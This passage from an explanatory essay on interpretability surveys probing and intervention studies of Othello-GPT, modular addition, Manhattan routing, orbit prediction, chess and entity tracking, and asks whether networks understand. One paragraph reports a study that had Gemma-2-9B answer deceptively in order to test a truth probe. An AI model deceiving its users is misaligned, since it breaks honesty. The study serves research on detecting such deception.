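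3. Test the probe on games it hasn't seen.

The simplest kind is a *linear* probe. Like a single unit, it adds up its weighted inputs, here the activations, plus a constant. It outputs "yes" if the total is positive. You can picture each set of activations as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear probe succeeds if a flat surface separates the "yes" points from the "no" points. A *nonlinear* probe has ReLU units of its own, so it can find more complicated boundaries.

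The more powerful a probe is, the harder its success is to interpret. Every network passes along some trace of its input, and a probe might work out the answer from those traces even if the network never did. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. If that probe does just as well, the original probe's success isn't evidence of what the network learned. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) similarly argues that a probe's high accuracy on a language model doesn't by itself show that the model learned the representation in training.

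Another control uses random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe for nouns might do well just by memorising which words are nouns. If so, it should also learn labels that researchers assign to words at random.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but not who holds them, because one move can flip discs in several directions at once.

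In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc (the four central squares are filled from the start). They did not give the model the rules or any information about the board, so nothing initially marked A4 and A5 as neighbours.

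On games outside its training data, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The rate was 5.17% for a second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games.

To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%. The training data may have included some of the same positions, since different sequences can lead to the same board, but the network couldn't have memorised the sequences that began with C5.

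They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. Someone who always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

At one layer, the nonlinear probe misread the trained network 1.7% of the time and the untrained network 26.2% of the time. If the probe had been working out the board from traces of the moves, it should have done about as well on both, so training had added something that made the board much easier to read. But the linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network didn't store the board in a simple linear form.

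### Changing the board inside the network

The next question is whether the network uses the board that the probe reads. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the apparent colour of one disc:

1. They stopped the network at a middle layer and took its activations for the latest move.
2. They chose an altered board, in which a white disc on E6 might be black, and computed a loss that measured how far the probe's reading was from it.
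3. They adjusted the activations in small steps to lower that loss. This is gradient descent again, but applied to the activations instead of the weights.
4. They let the network compute its next layer, which undid part of the change because it also drew on unaltered activations from earlier moves. They made the change again there, and so on up to the last layer.
5. They compared the network's preferred moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

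For an altered board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N moves and counted an error for every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it, measured against the same altered boards. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

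A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The average was 0.06 errors with the intervention and 2.59 without it. This result is more impressive because these boards never occur in the training games, so the network can't have learned from those games which moves go with them. The intervention also made the network produce the particular moves that someone who believed in the altered board would predict, whereas jamming a transistor only breaks something.

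Kenneth Li has compared the experiment to investigating how a crow outside your window can call out legal moves in a board game it can hear but not see. In the version retold in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), you find seeds on the crow's perch arranged like the discs on your board. You move some seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only in the new arrangement. It would then be hard to argue that the crow was just repeating familiar sounds.

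### "Mine" and "yours"

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the network that Li's team had trained on random games, without changing its weights. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. At the best layer, these probes were right 99.6% of the time. Linear probes for black and white never got above 75.0%, and guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gets 61.8%.

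Recording ownership is useful because the network has to predict moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both with the colours swapped. If it tracks "mine" and "yours", it can use the same procedure on every turn.

We can also work out why the earlier linear probes failed. A disc is black when exactly one of the statements "this disc belongs to the opponent" and "black is about to move" is true. If it is the opponent's and white is about to move, it is black, and if it isn't the opponent's and black is about to move, it is also black. A single logistic unit can't determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and a linear probe has the same limitation. A nonlinear probe can combine ownership with whose turn it is, as networks A and B combine their two inputs. So the nonlinear probe was probably computing part of the answer itself, by converting the network's terms (own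 or opponent's) into the researchers' terms (black or white).

The better description also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc from "yours" to "mine" just by adding a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no intervention. Erasing a disc by adding the list for "empty" averaged 0.02 errors.

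The network was the same in both papers, but the researchers asked a different question, and a code that had looked complicated turned out to be simple. Part of the network's opacity therefore came from the concepts the observers were using. This fits the definition of opacity as relative to a person and a time. It also means that a failed search for a representation is weak evidence that there isn't one, because the researchers may have been looking for the wrong thing. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of probes, which can only find properties that somebody chose in advance.

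But "mine" and "yours" let researchers better predict what the network would do when they changed it, so the new terms captured something about the network and were not just a matter of taste. If the network understood anything about Othello in 2023, it had understood just as much in 2022, when nobody could describe its representation of the board so simply.

Even this description doesn't explain the whole network. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to compute the board first and the legal moves afterwards. But from about the thirtieth move, it sometimes computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. They suggest simpler methods may be enough when few squares are left. Changing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the moves, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network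 seems to have more than one way of finding a legal move.

### Do other networks learn the same board?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object to relying on probes because a probe may pick up a coincidental correlation, and because separate probes for each square show little about how a network arranges the squares in relation to one another.

They therefore trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When the models were trained on the full set of random games, each one's first choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%. Training on ordinary text beforehand often made a model worse at the game.

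The researchers then looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's. If two models represented the board in the same way, the transformation should match the corresponding parts. In some cases, it did so with 99% accuracy without learning from any matched examples. Yuan and Søgaard consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

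Agreement between the models is good evidence that the board representation isn't a quirk of one network. But all seven models learned from the same games, so they could share shortcuts as well as a board representation. Agreement between two models also can't show that either of them uses what they share. The interventions are better evidence of that.

### Information that a network carries but doesn't use

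Othello networks can also contain information that they don't use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks on the game and also found that linear probes could read "mine" and "yours". In an eight-layer network, the probes were most accurate in the last few layers, at 99.5%, but changing the board representation in the last two layers made no difference to the network's moves. Such changes affected its moves mainly when made in the middle layers and early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues think the network no longer uses the board representation by the time it reaches the last layers, so the probe there reads information left over from earlier computation.

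They also trained a network with one layer and one attention component. It played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe could read much of the board from it, but changing this internal board had no effect on its choices. A network with four layers did use its internal board. So a probe alone couldn't have shown which network used its board, which is the difference that matters to Dr Decode.

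Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations in the parts of the network that processed the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but replacing them didn't affect the answer.

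In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used an existing probe that reads from the activations whether a statement is true. To see what the probe relied on, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few *features* from a list of thousands. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept.

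They ranked the features by how heavily the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 in each ranking had only 12 features in common, which is far more than chance would produce but still a small minority. Removing features that were high in both rankings changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

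Removing the features that did affect the answers made the model more likely to say "false" whatever the facts were, rather than more or less honest. In one test of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true".

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a gap appears between what a probe can read from a model and what affects the model's answers. The study tested six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at eight points in training. After 1,000 training steps, a probe could already read the target information almost perfectly at every size. But pushing the activations in the direction the probe found did not detectably change the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training time. In four others, all early in training, it pushed the answers the wrong way.

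The experiment showed that the information was readable without being causal, which is weaker than Xun's description of it as becoming readable before it becomes causal. Only one combination had a clear positive effect, and that effect was gone by the next saved copy. Xun also tested only the weakest kind of intervention, a single push at a single place, and changing several layers at once, as in the Othello experiments, might have worked. The tasks were narrow and concerned only the form of an answer, and a repetition on another family of models gave weak support. The earliest copy had already had 1,000 steps of training, so there was no untrained network for comparison, and some of what the probe read may have been present in the wording of the questions.

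These limits matter less for the practical lesson, which the Othello and Gemma studies both support. If someone claims a chatbot "knows" a statement is false because a probe can read this from its activations, they have tested only the first condition for representation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that probing alone generally doesn't explain a network's mechanism, and that researchers should combine it with interventions.

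### A network whose algorithm researchers recovered

For one small network, researchers have worked out the whole procedure, not just single representations. Nanda and a different group of colleagues trained it to add numbers modulo 113. This is ordinary addition, except that the count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock returns to 1 after 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The researchers kept some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums out of the training data.

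Beckmann and Queloz recount that the network first memorised its training examples, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly began to get the new ones right too. This happened only when the training procedure penalised large weights, which favoured replacing the stored answers with something more compact.

The researchers found that the network had learned to add by turning:

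1. It represents each number a as an angle, a/113 of a full turn, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines the two angles using standard formulas such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. A total above 112 goes past the starting point, so the network never has to subtract 113.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when turning back by c returns exactly to the start.

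One circle isn't precise enough, because the cosine is almost flat near its peak. The network therefore does the same calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds, and adds up the results:

score for c = sum over the speeds k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The next table works this out for 55 + 71 with three speeds, chosen here for illustration:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 30 | k = 45 | Total |
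|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.80 | 0.1 |
| 17 | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.83 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 0.96 | −0.47 | 1.00 | 1.5 |

The slowest circle gives 13 and 14 almost the same score. Each of the faster circles gives a high score to some wrong answer, but those wrong answers differ, and only 13 scores high on all three.

To check the explanation, the researchers disabled the parts of the network that carried out this procedure and measured how well the rest did. Then they disabled the rest and tested those parts alone. They repeated this at different points in training and found that the procedure had formed gradually, well before the score on new sums rose sharply. The score rose while the network was discarding its memorised answers, so anyone watching only the scores would have thought the learning happened later than it did.

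### Did the explanation weaken the case for understanding?

Explaining this network should raise our credence that it understands its task, because the explanation shows that the network contains a correct method for every sum modulo 113, including those it had never seen. This answers at least one doubt, that the network was a lookup table with a few lucky guesses. Weizenbaum expected explanation to have the opposite effect and make a program seem less intelligent.

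The explanation also shows that the network has a method only for adding modulo 113. By the working definition, it understands this kind of addition to some degree, because it gets unfamiliar cases right but can't adapt when the kind of problem changes. A sceptic can object that a clock also adds hours by turning, though nobody thinks a clock understands arithmetic. Knowing the whole algorithm doesn't settle that argument, because it is about what understanding requires.

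An explanation can also show that a network has not learned its task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. It did so reliably, but when they looked inside, they found that it was relying on actors' names, which happened to go with good or bad reviews in the training data. Swapping one name for another often reversed its judgment. Both networks performed well, and only the explanations showed which of them had learned the task.

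### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models can understand things in a literal sense. They start from a common idea in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three tiers, each with its own kind of evidence inside a network:

| Tier | What the model connects | Evidence inside the network |
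|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature that responds to all of them and affects the output |
| State-of-the-world | Features that go together in reality, such as Michael Jordan and basketball | Links between features, or a record that changes with events, as in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A *circuit*, a set of components that carries out a general procedure |

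Their main example of the first tier comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an early Anthropic model. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a feature in it that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and that reached its highest values only for that bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Their main example of the third tier is the modular-addition network.

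An anonymous reviewer suggested a good objection. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, the fast winds high in the atmosphere, but a suitable classifier could find them in its output. We wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams, so why should we say that Othello-GPT understands the board?

One of Beckmann and Queloz's three replies is that linear probes can read Othello-GPT's board, so the network stores it in an orderly form that people can follow. Ease of reading seems a poor test of understanding, since a printed encyclopedia is easy to read but understands nothing. A better reason to care about linearity is that later units can easily use information in that form, because every unit in a network starts by computing a weighted sum.

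Another reply is that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so plotting them in two dimensions roughly reproduces the grid. But those who give this reply admit they haven't shown that the network relies on this layout. Li's team had also found a fainter version of the layout when they trained probes on an untrained network.

Their last and strongest reply is that changing the board represented inside the network changes the moves it predicts. This distinguishes Othello-GPT from a network that carries the information without using it, but not from the climate model, whose forecast would also change if you changed the winds that make up a jet stream. It may be better to accept the comparison. A climate model draws correct conclusions in some new conditions, but it can't reason back from a storm to what would have prevented it. Othello-GPT finds legal moves even on boards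 that legal play can't produce, but these experiments didn't test whether it could work out which earlier move would have prevented a given position. By the working definition, both would have some of the abilities that understanding involves.

Another problem for the third and highest tier is that a pocket calculator seems to reach it too, since it has a circuit that carries out a general procedure for addition. Defenders could reply that the network learned its method, while engineers built the calculator's in. But then two identical circuits could differ in understanding because of their origins. Some philosophers would accept this, since they think a state gets its function from its history. It seems simpler to say that the tiers classify what a system has learned and don't measure how much it understands, since a network can learn one principle perfectly and never use it outside a single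 task.

Beckmann and Queloz also concede that a circuit is fixed when training ends. They call the understanding it provides "crystallized" and treat as a separate question whether a model can find and apply a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem.

### What researchers have found in larger models

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model, handled a medical case. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances, which can be a symptom of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

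The model could have gone straight from the words in the question to words that often appear near them, or it could have identified the disease first. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the researchers traced which features activated which, and found that the symptoms activated a group of features for preeclampsia, which then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder, the rival diagnosis that its features also represented. This is good evidence that the model used a diagnosis to answer this question, but it covers only one question, and the tracing method only approximates the model's computation.

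A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues found a more general method of addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does not use a circle with 12 positions, as the modular-addition network might lead us to expect. It does the addition with just 28 units in one layer, and uses the same units for ordinary sums, days of the week and hours.

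These units also work with circles, but theirs have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions, which suit decimal numbers. On a circle of five, 4, 9, 14 and 19 all fall at the same position, so the model needs the larger circles as well. A single mechanism serves questions that look quite different, and Budding looks for this kind of common factor as a sign of tacit knowledge. The finding also shows that guessing a large model's method from a small one's is unreliable, even when the guess is sensible.

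Larger models contain cruder mechanisms too. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the answer ends in 5, which together give 95. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that a model uses for many kinds of input from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the second group damaged the model's ability to recite text and recall facts but largely spared its logical reasoning. So a model can contain both memorised answers and general procedures, and evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

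A language model can have a reliable mechanism for a task and still get the task wrong, because less reliable mechanisms also affect its answer. Researchers have found circuits in language models that correctly judge whether an argument is valid, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible its statements are can override these circuits. The models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. Rai and colleagues found a similar conflict when models had to balance brackets. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

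Queloz and Beckmann changed their account of understanding to allow for this. They now say a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry" that suits the task, is applied correctly, and controls the model's output. They separate the *depth* of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its *hold*, which depends on how reliably the circuitry determines the answer. A model that judges arguments badly might have shallow circuitry that always determines its answer, or good circuitry that is often overridden.

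They also warn against assuming that a model has only one good mechanism for a task. When Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, they found several sets with little overlap. An inactive circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't understand what it is doing, because another circuit may be performing the task.

The new definition is an improvement, but it could make claims of understanding too easy to defend. Whenever a model failed, someone could say that it understood the subject but something else had overridden that understanding. In the bracket experiments, researchers identified the reliable mechanisms and strengthened them, which restored the correct answers. Without such evidence, a wrong answer should still make us less confident that the model understands.

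## Testing whether the representation amounts to a coherent world model

The interventions on Othello-GPT showed that the network keeps a record of the board and uses it to choose moves. They didn't show whether the record is coherent, meaning that the network treats a position the same way whichever moves led to it. Someone whose picture of a town changes depending on which road they arrived by might still find the post office most days, but they might get lost when a road is closed.

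### A game you can play without looking

A long run of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a stacking game. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row first. The only illegal move is to choose a full column.

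Suppose each of the seven columns can hold up to 1,000 discs. A player who picks columns at random can't make an illegal move in the first 1,000 moves, because no column can be full before then. Even after that, mistakes are rare for a long time. Each column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of possible boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. If we check only whether the next move is legal, a player who knows nothing about the board looks almost perfect.

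Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which is right about every possible next move after every possible history has fully recovered the rules and the board. But a model can be nearly right about next moves and still be far from recovering the board. For example, two boards with 1,000 rows might differ only in the first column, which holds 997 discs on one and 990 on the other. If the other six columns are half empty, all seven moves are legal on both boards. You have to look four moves ahead to tell them apart, because only the second board has room for four more discs in the first column.

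### Two tests of coherence

The tests that Vafa and colleagues propose apply to any world with a finite list of states and fixed rules for which state each action leads to. Computer scientists call this a deterministic finite automaton. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for any two states in such a system, some sequence of actions is allowed from one but not from the other, provided the list contains no duplicate states.

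The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model correctly captures how their allowed continuations differ.

To state this formally, let W(q) be the set of continuations that the world allows from state q, and M(s) the set that the model allows after history s. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so in the main experiment the researchers counted a continuation as allowed only if the model gave each step a probability above 1%. The model has recovered the world if

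M(s) = W(q) for every state q and every history s that leads to q

For two histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states q₁ and q₂, the *boundary* B(W) is the set of continuations that q₁ allows and q₂ forbids, each cut off at the first forbidden step. The model has its own boundary B(M), defined in the same way from M(s₁) and M(s₂). Writing X \ Y for "in X but not in Y", the two scores for distinction are:

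recall = |B(W) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B(W)|

precision = |B(M) ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B(M)|

Recall is low if the model misses real differences between the states, and precision is low if it shows differences that don't exist. In the compression test, both histories lead to the same state, so there are no real differences to miss, and the researchers measure only precision. A pair of histories passes if B(M) is empty and fails otherwise, which is a strict standard.

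The random player passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all histories alike. But it misses every difference between boards, so its recall on the distinction test is zero. This is why a model has to pass both tests to count as having a coherent world model.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then applied the tests to networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. They represented the street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, took start and end points from real taxi rides, and turned routes between such points into lists of turns. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after varying the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

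All three networks could produce legal routes between new pairs of points at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could usually read the current intersection from the activations. But the networks did much worse on the new tests:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
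|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route would not otherwise fit. Even the map from the random-walk network, which had done best, contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross the others. Random errors couldn't explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

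The faulty maps mattered when the networks had to leave the planned route. At each turn, there was a 1% chance that the researchers would replace the network's choice with another legal turn, forcing it to find a new way to the destination. The share of legal routes fell from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes, but stayed at 99% for the one trained on random walks. When the researchers replaced three quarters of the second network's turns, 74% of its routes were still legal. So a network can fail the compression test half the time and still handle detours well.

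Random walks probably helped because they include many turns that no sensible driver would make. The random-walk network was also trained on far more data than the others, so the kind of route may not explain the whole difference.

The training method also affects how coherent a network's world model is. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several steps ahead instead of one. This made histories with the same future look more alike inside the network, as the compression test requires, but it could also create false shortcuts. When a tiny model learned the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, it strengthened a link from A to D that appeared in neither. The researchers therefore added a penalty that kept the network's internal forecasts close to the states it later reached. On the Manhattan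 data, this produced more legal routes and made the network more robust to disruptions of those routes. So at least part of the incoherence comes from the usual training method rather than from a fixed limit on what networks can learn.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

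In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then gave it a new task, predicting forces from only a few examples. If the network had organised what it learned around masses, distances and speeds, those examples should have been enough for it to work out the other forces.

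They trained it further on 1% of the forces acting on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. In a larger experiment, they searched for the formula that best matched the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and speeds led to Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

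The results were just as bad when the researchers used pairs of bodies with similar masses, which affect each other's paths. This suggests the network didn't fail merely because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and so can't be learned from it.

A better objection concerns the design of the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Nothing told the network at the start of training that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it learned only a rough version of the layout. Without accurate distances, it had little hope of finding a law that depends on r². Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions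 the network could use, and tested how well a linear probe could read the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse (1 is a perfect score):

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

It's easy to see why two positions lead to Newton. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

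so a network that has only the last two positions must in effect work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. This second network actually made the more accurate long-range predictions.

Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough for understanding, and suspect that a network that fits ellipses would fail in unfamiliar situations. That seems likely for a planet moving between two stars, because its path isn't an ellipse. But their experiment shows that a network without Newton's world model may have Kepler's instead, and Kepler understood something about planets. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a world model the researcher has specified. And because Liu's team used probes without interventions, we don't know whether the networks use the forces and ellipses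 that the probes detected.

### A bag of heuristics

A model can behave coherently without using one general method. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two others, examines how Othello-GPT computes who owns each disc. The researchers found evidence of many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, rather than a general procedure for flipping discs that works anywhere on it. One rule is roughly that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to the opponent.

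That rule is sometimes wrong, because a move at A4 need not flip discs in that direction, but other rules usually correct the mistake in later layers. The network also has units that respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early on. Of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, individual units in three of the layers detected about 75% almost perfectly. The researchers say they can't rule out a short general algorithm alongside these rules, but their best guess is that the network uses only a bag of heuristics.

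Commenters on the post questioned whether this counts against the network. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and if a computer did them all at once, it would be hard to see any algorithm in them. One commenter added that Othello-GPT can't reuse the finished board from the previous move to work out the current one, because that board is complete only in a late layer and the network needs it in an early one. It may therefore have to track up to 60 moves with eight layers, and many overlapping rules might be close to the best it can do.

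Vafa and colleagues had tested the same network in their 2024 study. The version trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and played nearly perfectly after forced detours. The version trained on championship games failed both tests and broke down as soon as the researchers introduced detours. If the heuristic account is right, a large collection of imperfect local rules can produce a fairly coherent record of the board. The imaginary Dr Decode, who wanted to see the right process inside, would have to decide whether many rules that together give the right board are worse than a single rule that does.

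In the 2025 study, however, Vafa and colleagues took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to predict the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The researchers concluded that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. What the networks had learned still helped with other tasks. After further training to identify which colour had more discs, one network was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that had never learned to predict moves.

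### Chess positions chosen to cause mistakes

A network can also do well because it hasn't been tested on difficult positions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks, each with 86 million parameters, and asked whether any of them was *sound*, meaning it never makes an illegal move after any sequence of legal moves. The networks trained on the largest sets of games chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Even at 99.9% per move, a network that makes 75 moves has about a 7% chance of making at least one illegal move.

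The researchers then wrote an attacker that plays white and makes only legal moves. It picks the move after which the network would give the highest probability to a single illegal reply. A network trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this attacker, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random.

A network trained on 16 million games between people seemed much sounder. The attacker succeeded in just under 40% of games that started from openings in the training data, but in 86% when each side first made 30 random legal moves. None of the 24 networks was sound, and Balogh and Jelasity think this one had seemed sound because its sensible moves kept the game in familiar positions.

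They also found little sign that the networks used the board that a probe could read. Choosing white's moves to make the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible was a poor way to make the networks play illegal moves. This is harder to interpret because their probes read from the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues had found that changing the board in the last layers of Othello networks made no difference, although changing it in earlier layers did. The chess networks might likewise use a record of the board in earlier layers.

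### Where is the key?

Language models face a similar task when they read stories. If Dora puts a key in a basket and later moves it to a box, a reader has to recognize that the key is now in the box. Researchers call this *entity tracking*. Earlier studies tested it with lists of instructions about numbered boxes, and concluded that only models with many billions of parameters and a lot of training on computer code could do it reliably.

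Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short, more natural stories instead and gave the same task to 48 people. When people had to name an object's final location, their accuracy fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for the most complex ones they saw. When they only had to choose between two continuations, they averaged 79%. On this second task, a model with just 410 million parameters matched people, and two models with about 70 billion made almost no mistakes at any level of complexity. Replacing the objects with made-up words changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so they weren't just relying on where objects are usually found, such as keys in boxes.

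The comparison isn't entirely fair to people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer, while a model can draw on every word of the story when it answers. The experiment also measured only how often people and models were wrong, so the two may have made different kinds of mistakes.

That study didn't show how the models did its task, but *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had looked inside several models doing the older task with boxes. If a model kept track of every box as it read, a probe should be able to read the contents of every box at the end. In a model with 13 billion parameters, probes located the objects mentioned in the text less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. For the box the question asked about, they could tell whether an object was inside with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with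 50% for guessing. The model seemed to collect the relevant information from the whole text at once, only after the question specified a box.

Given an instruction to remove a jar from a box, the model attached a kind of tag to the jar that made the model less likely to mention it at all, instead of recording that the jar was no longer in that box. This should cause mistakes if, say, another box also contains a jar. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict several kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and then confirmed them. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem.

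### No understanding, or partial understanding?

Some people will conclude from these results that the networks never understood anything. A drawing in which the same street runs both north-west and east isn't a map of any possible city. If what a network "believes" about an intersection depends on how the taxi got there, it's hard to say it has any belief about the intersection. Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that belief-like states must cohere with one another supports this view.

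Others will reply that people are like this too. Many people who can drive to work by two different routes couldn't draw an accurate map of the streets between them. Even experienced chess players occasionally make an illegal move, and nobody concludes that they don't know the rules. The people who read Drożdż and Heilbron's stories lost track of objects about a quarter of the time, although they understood English.

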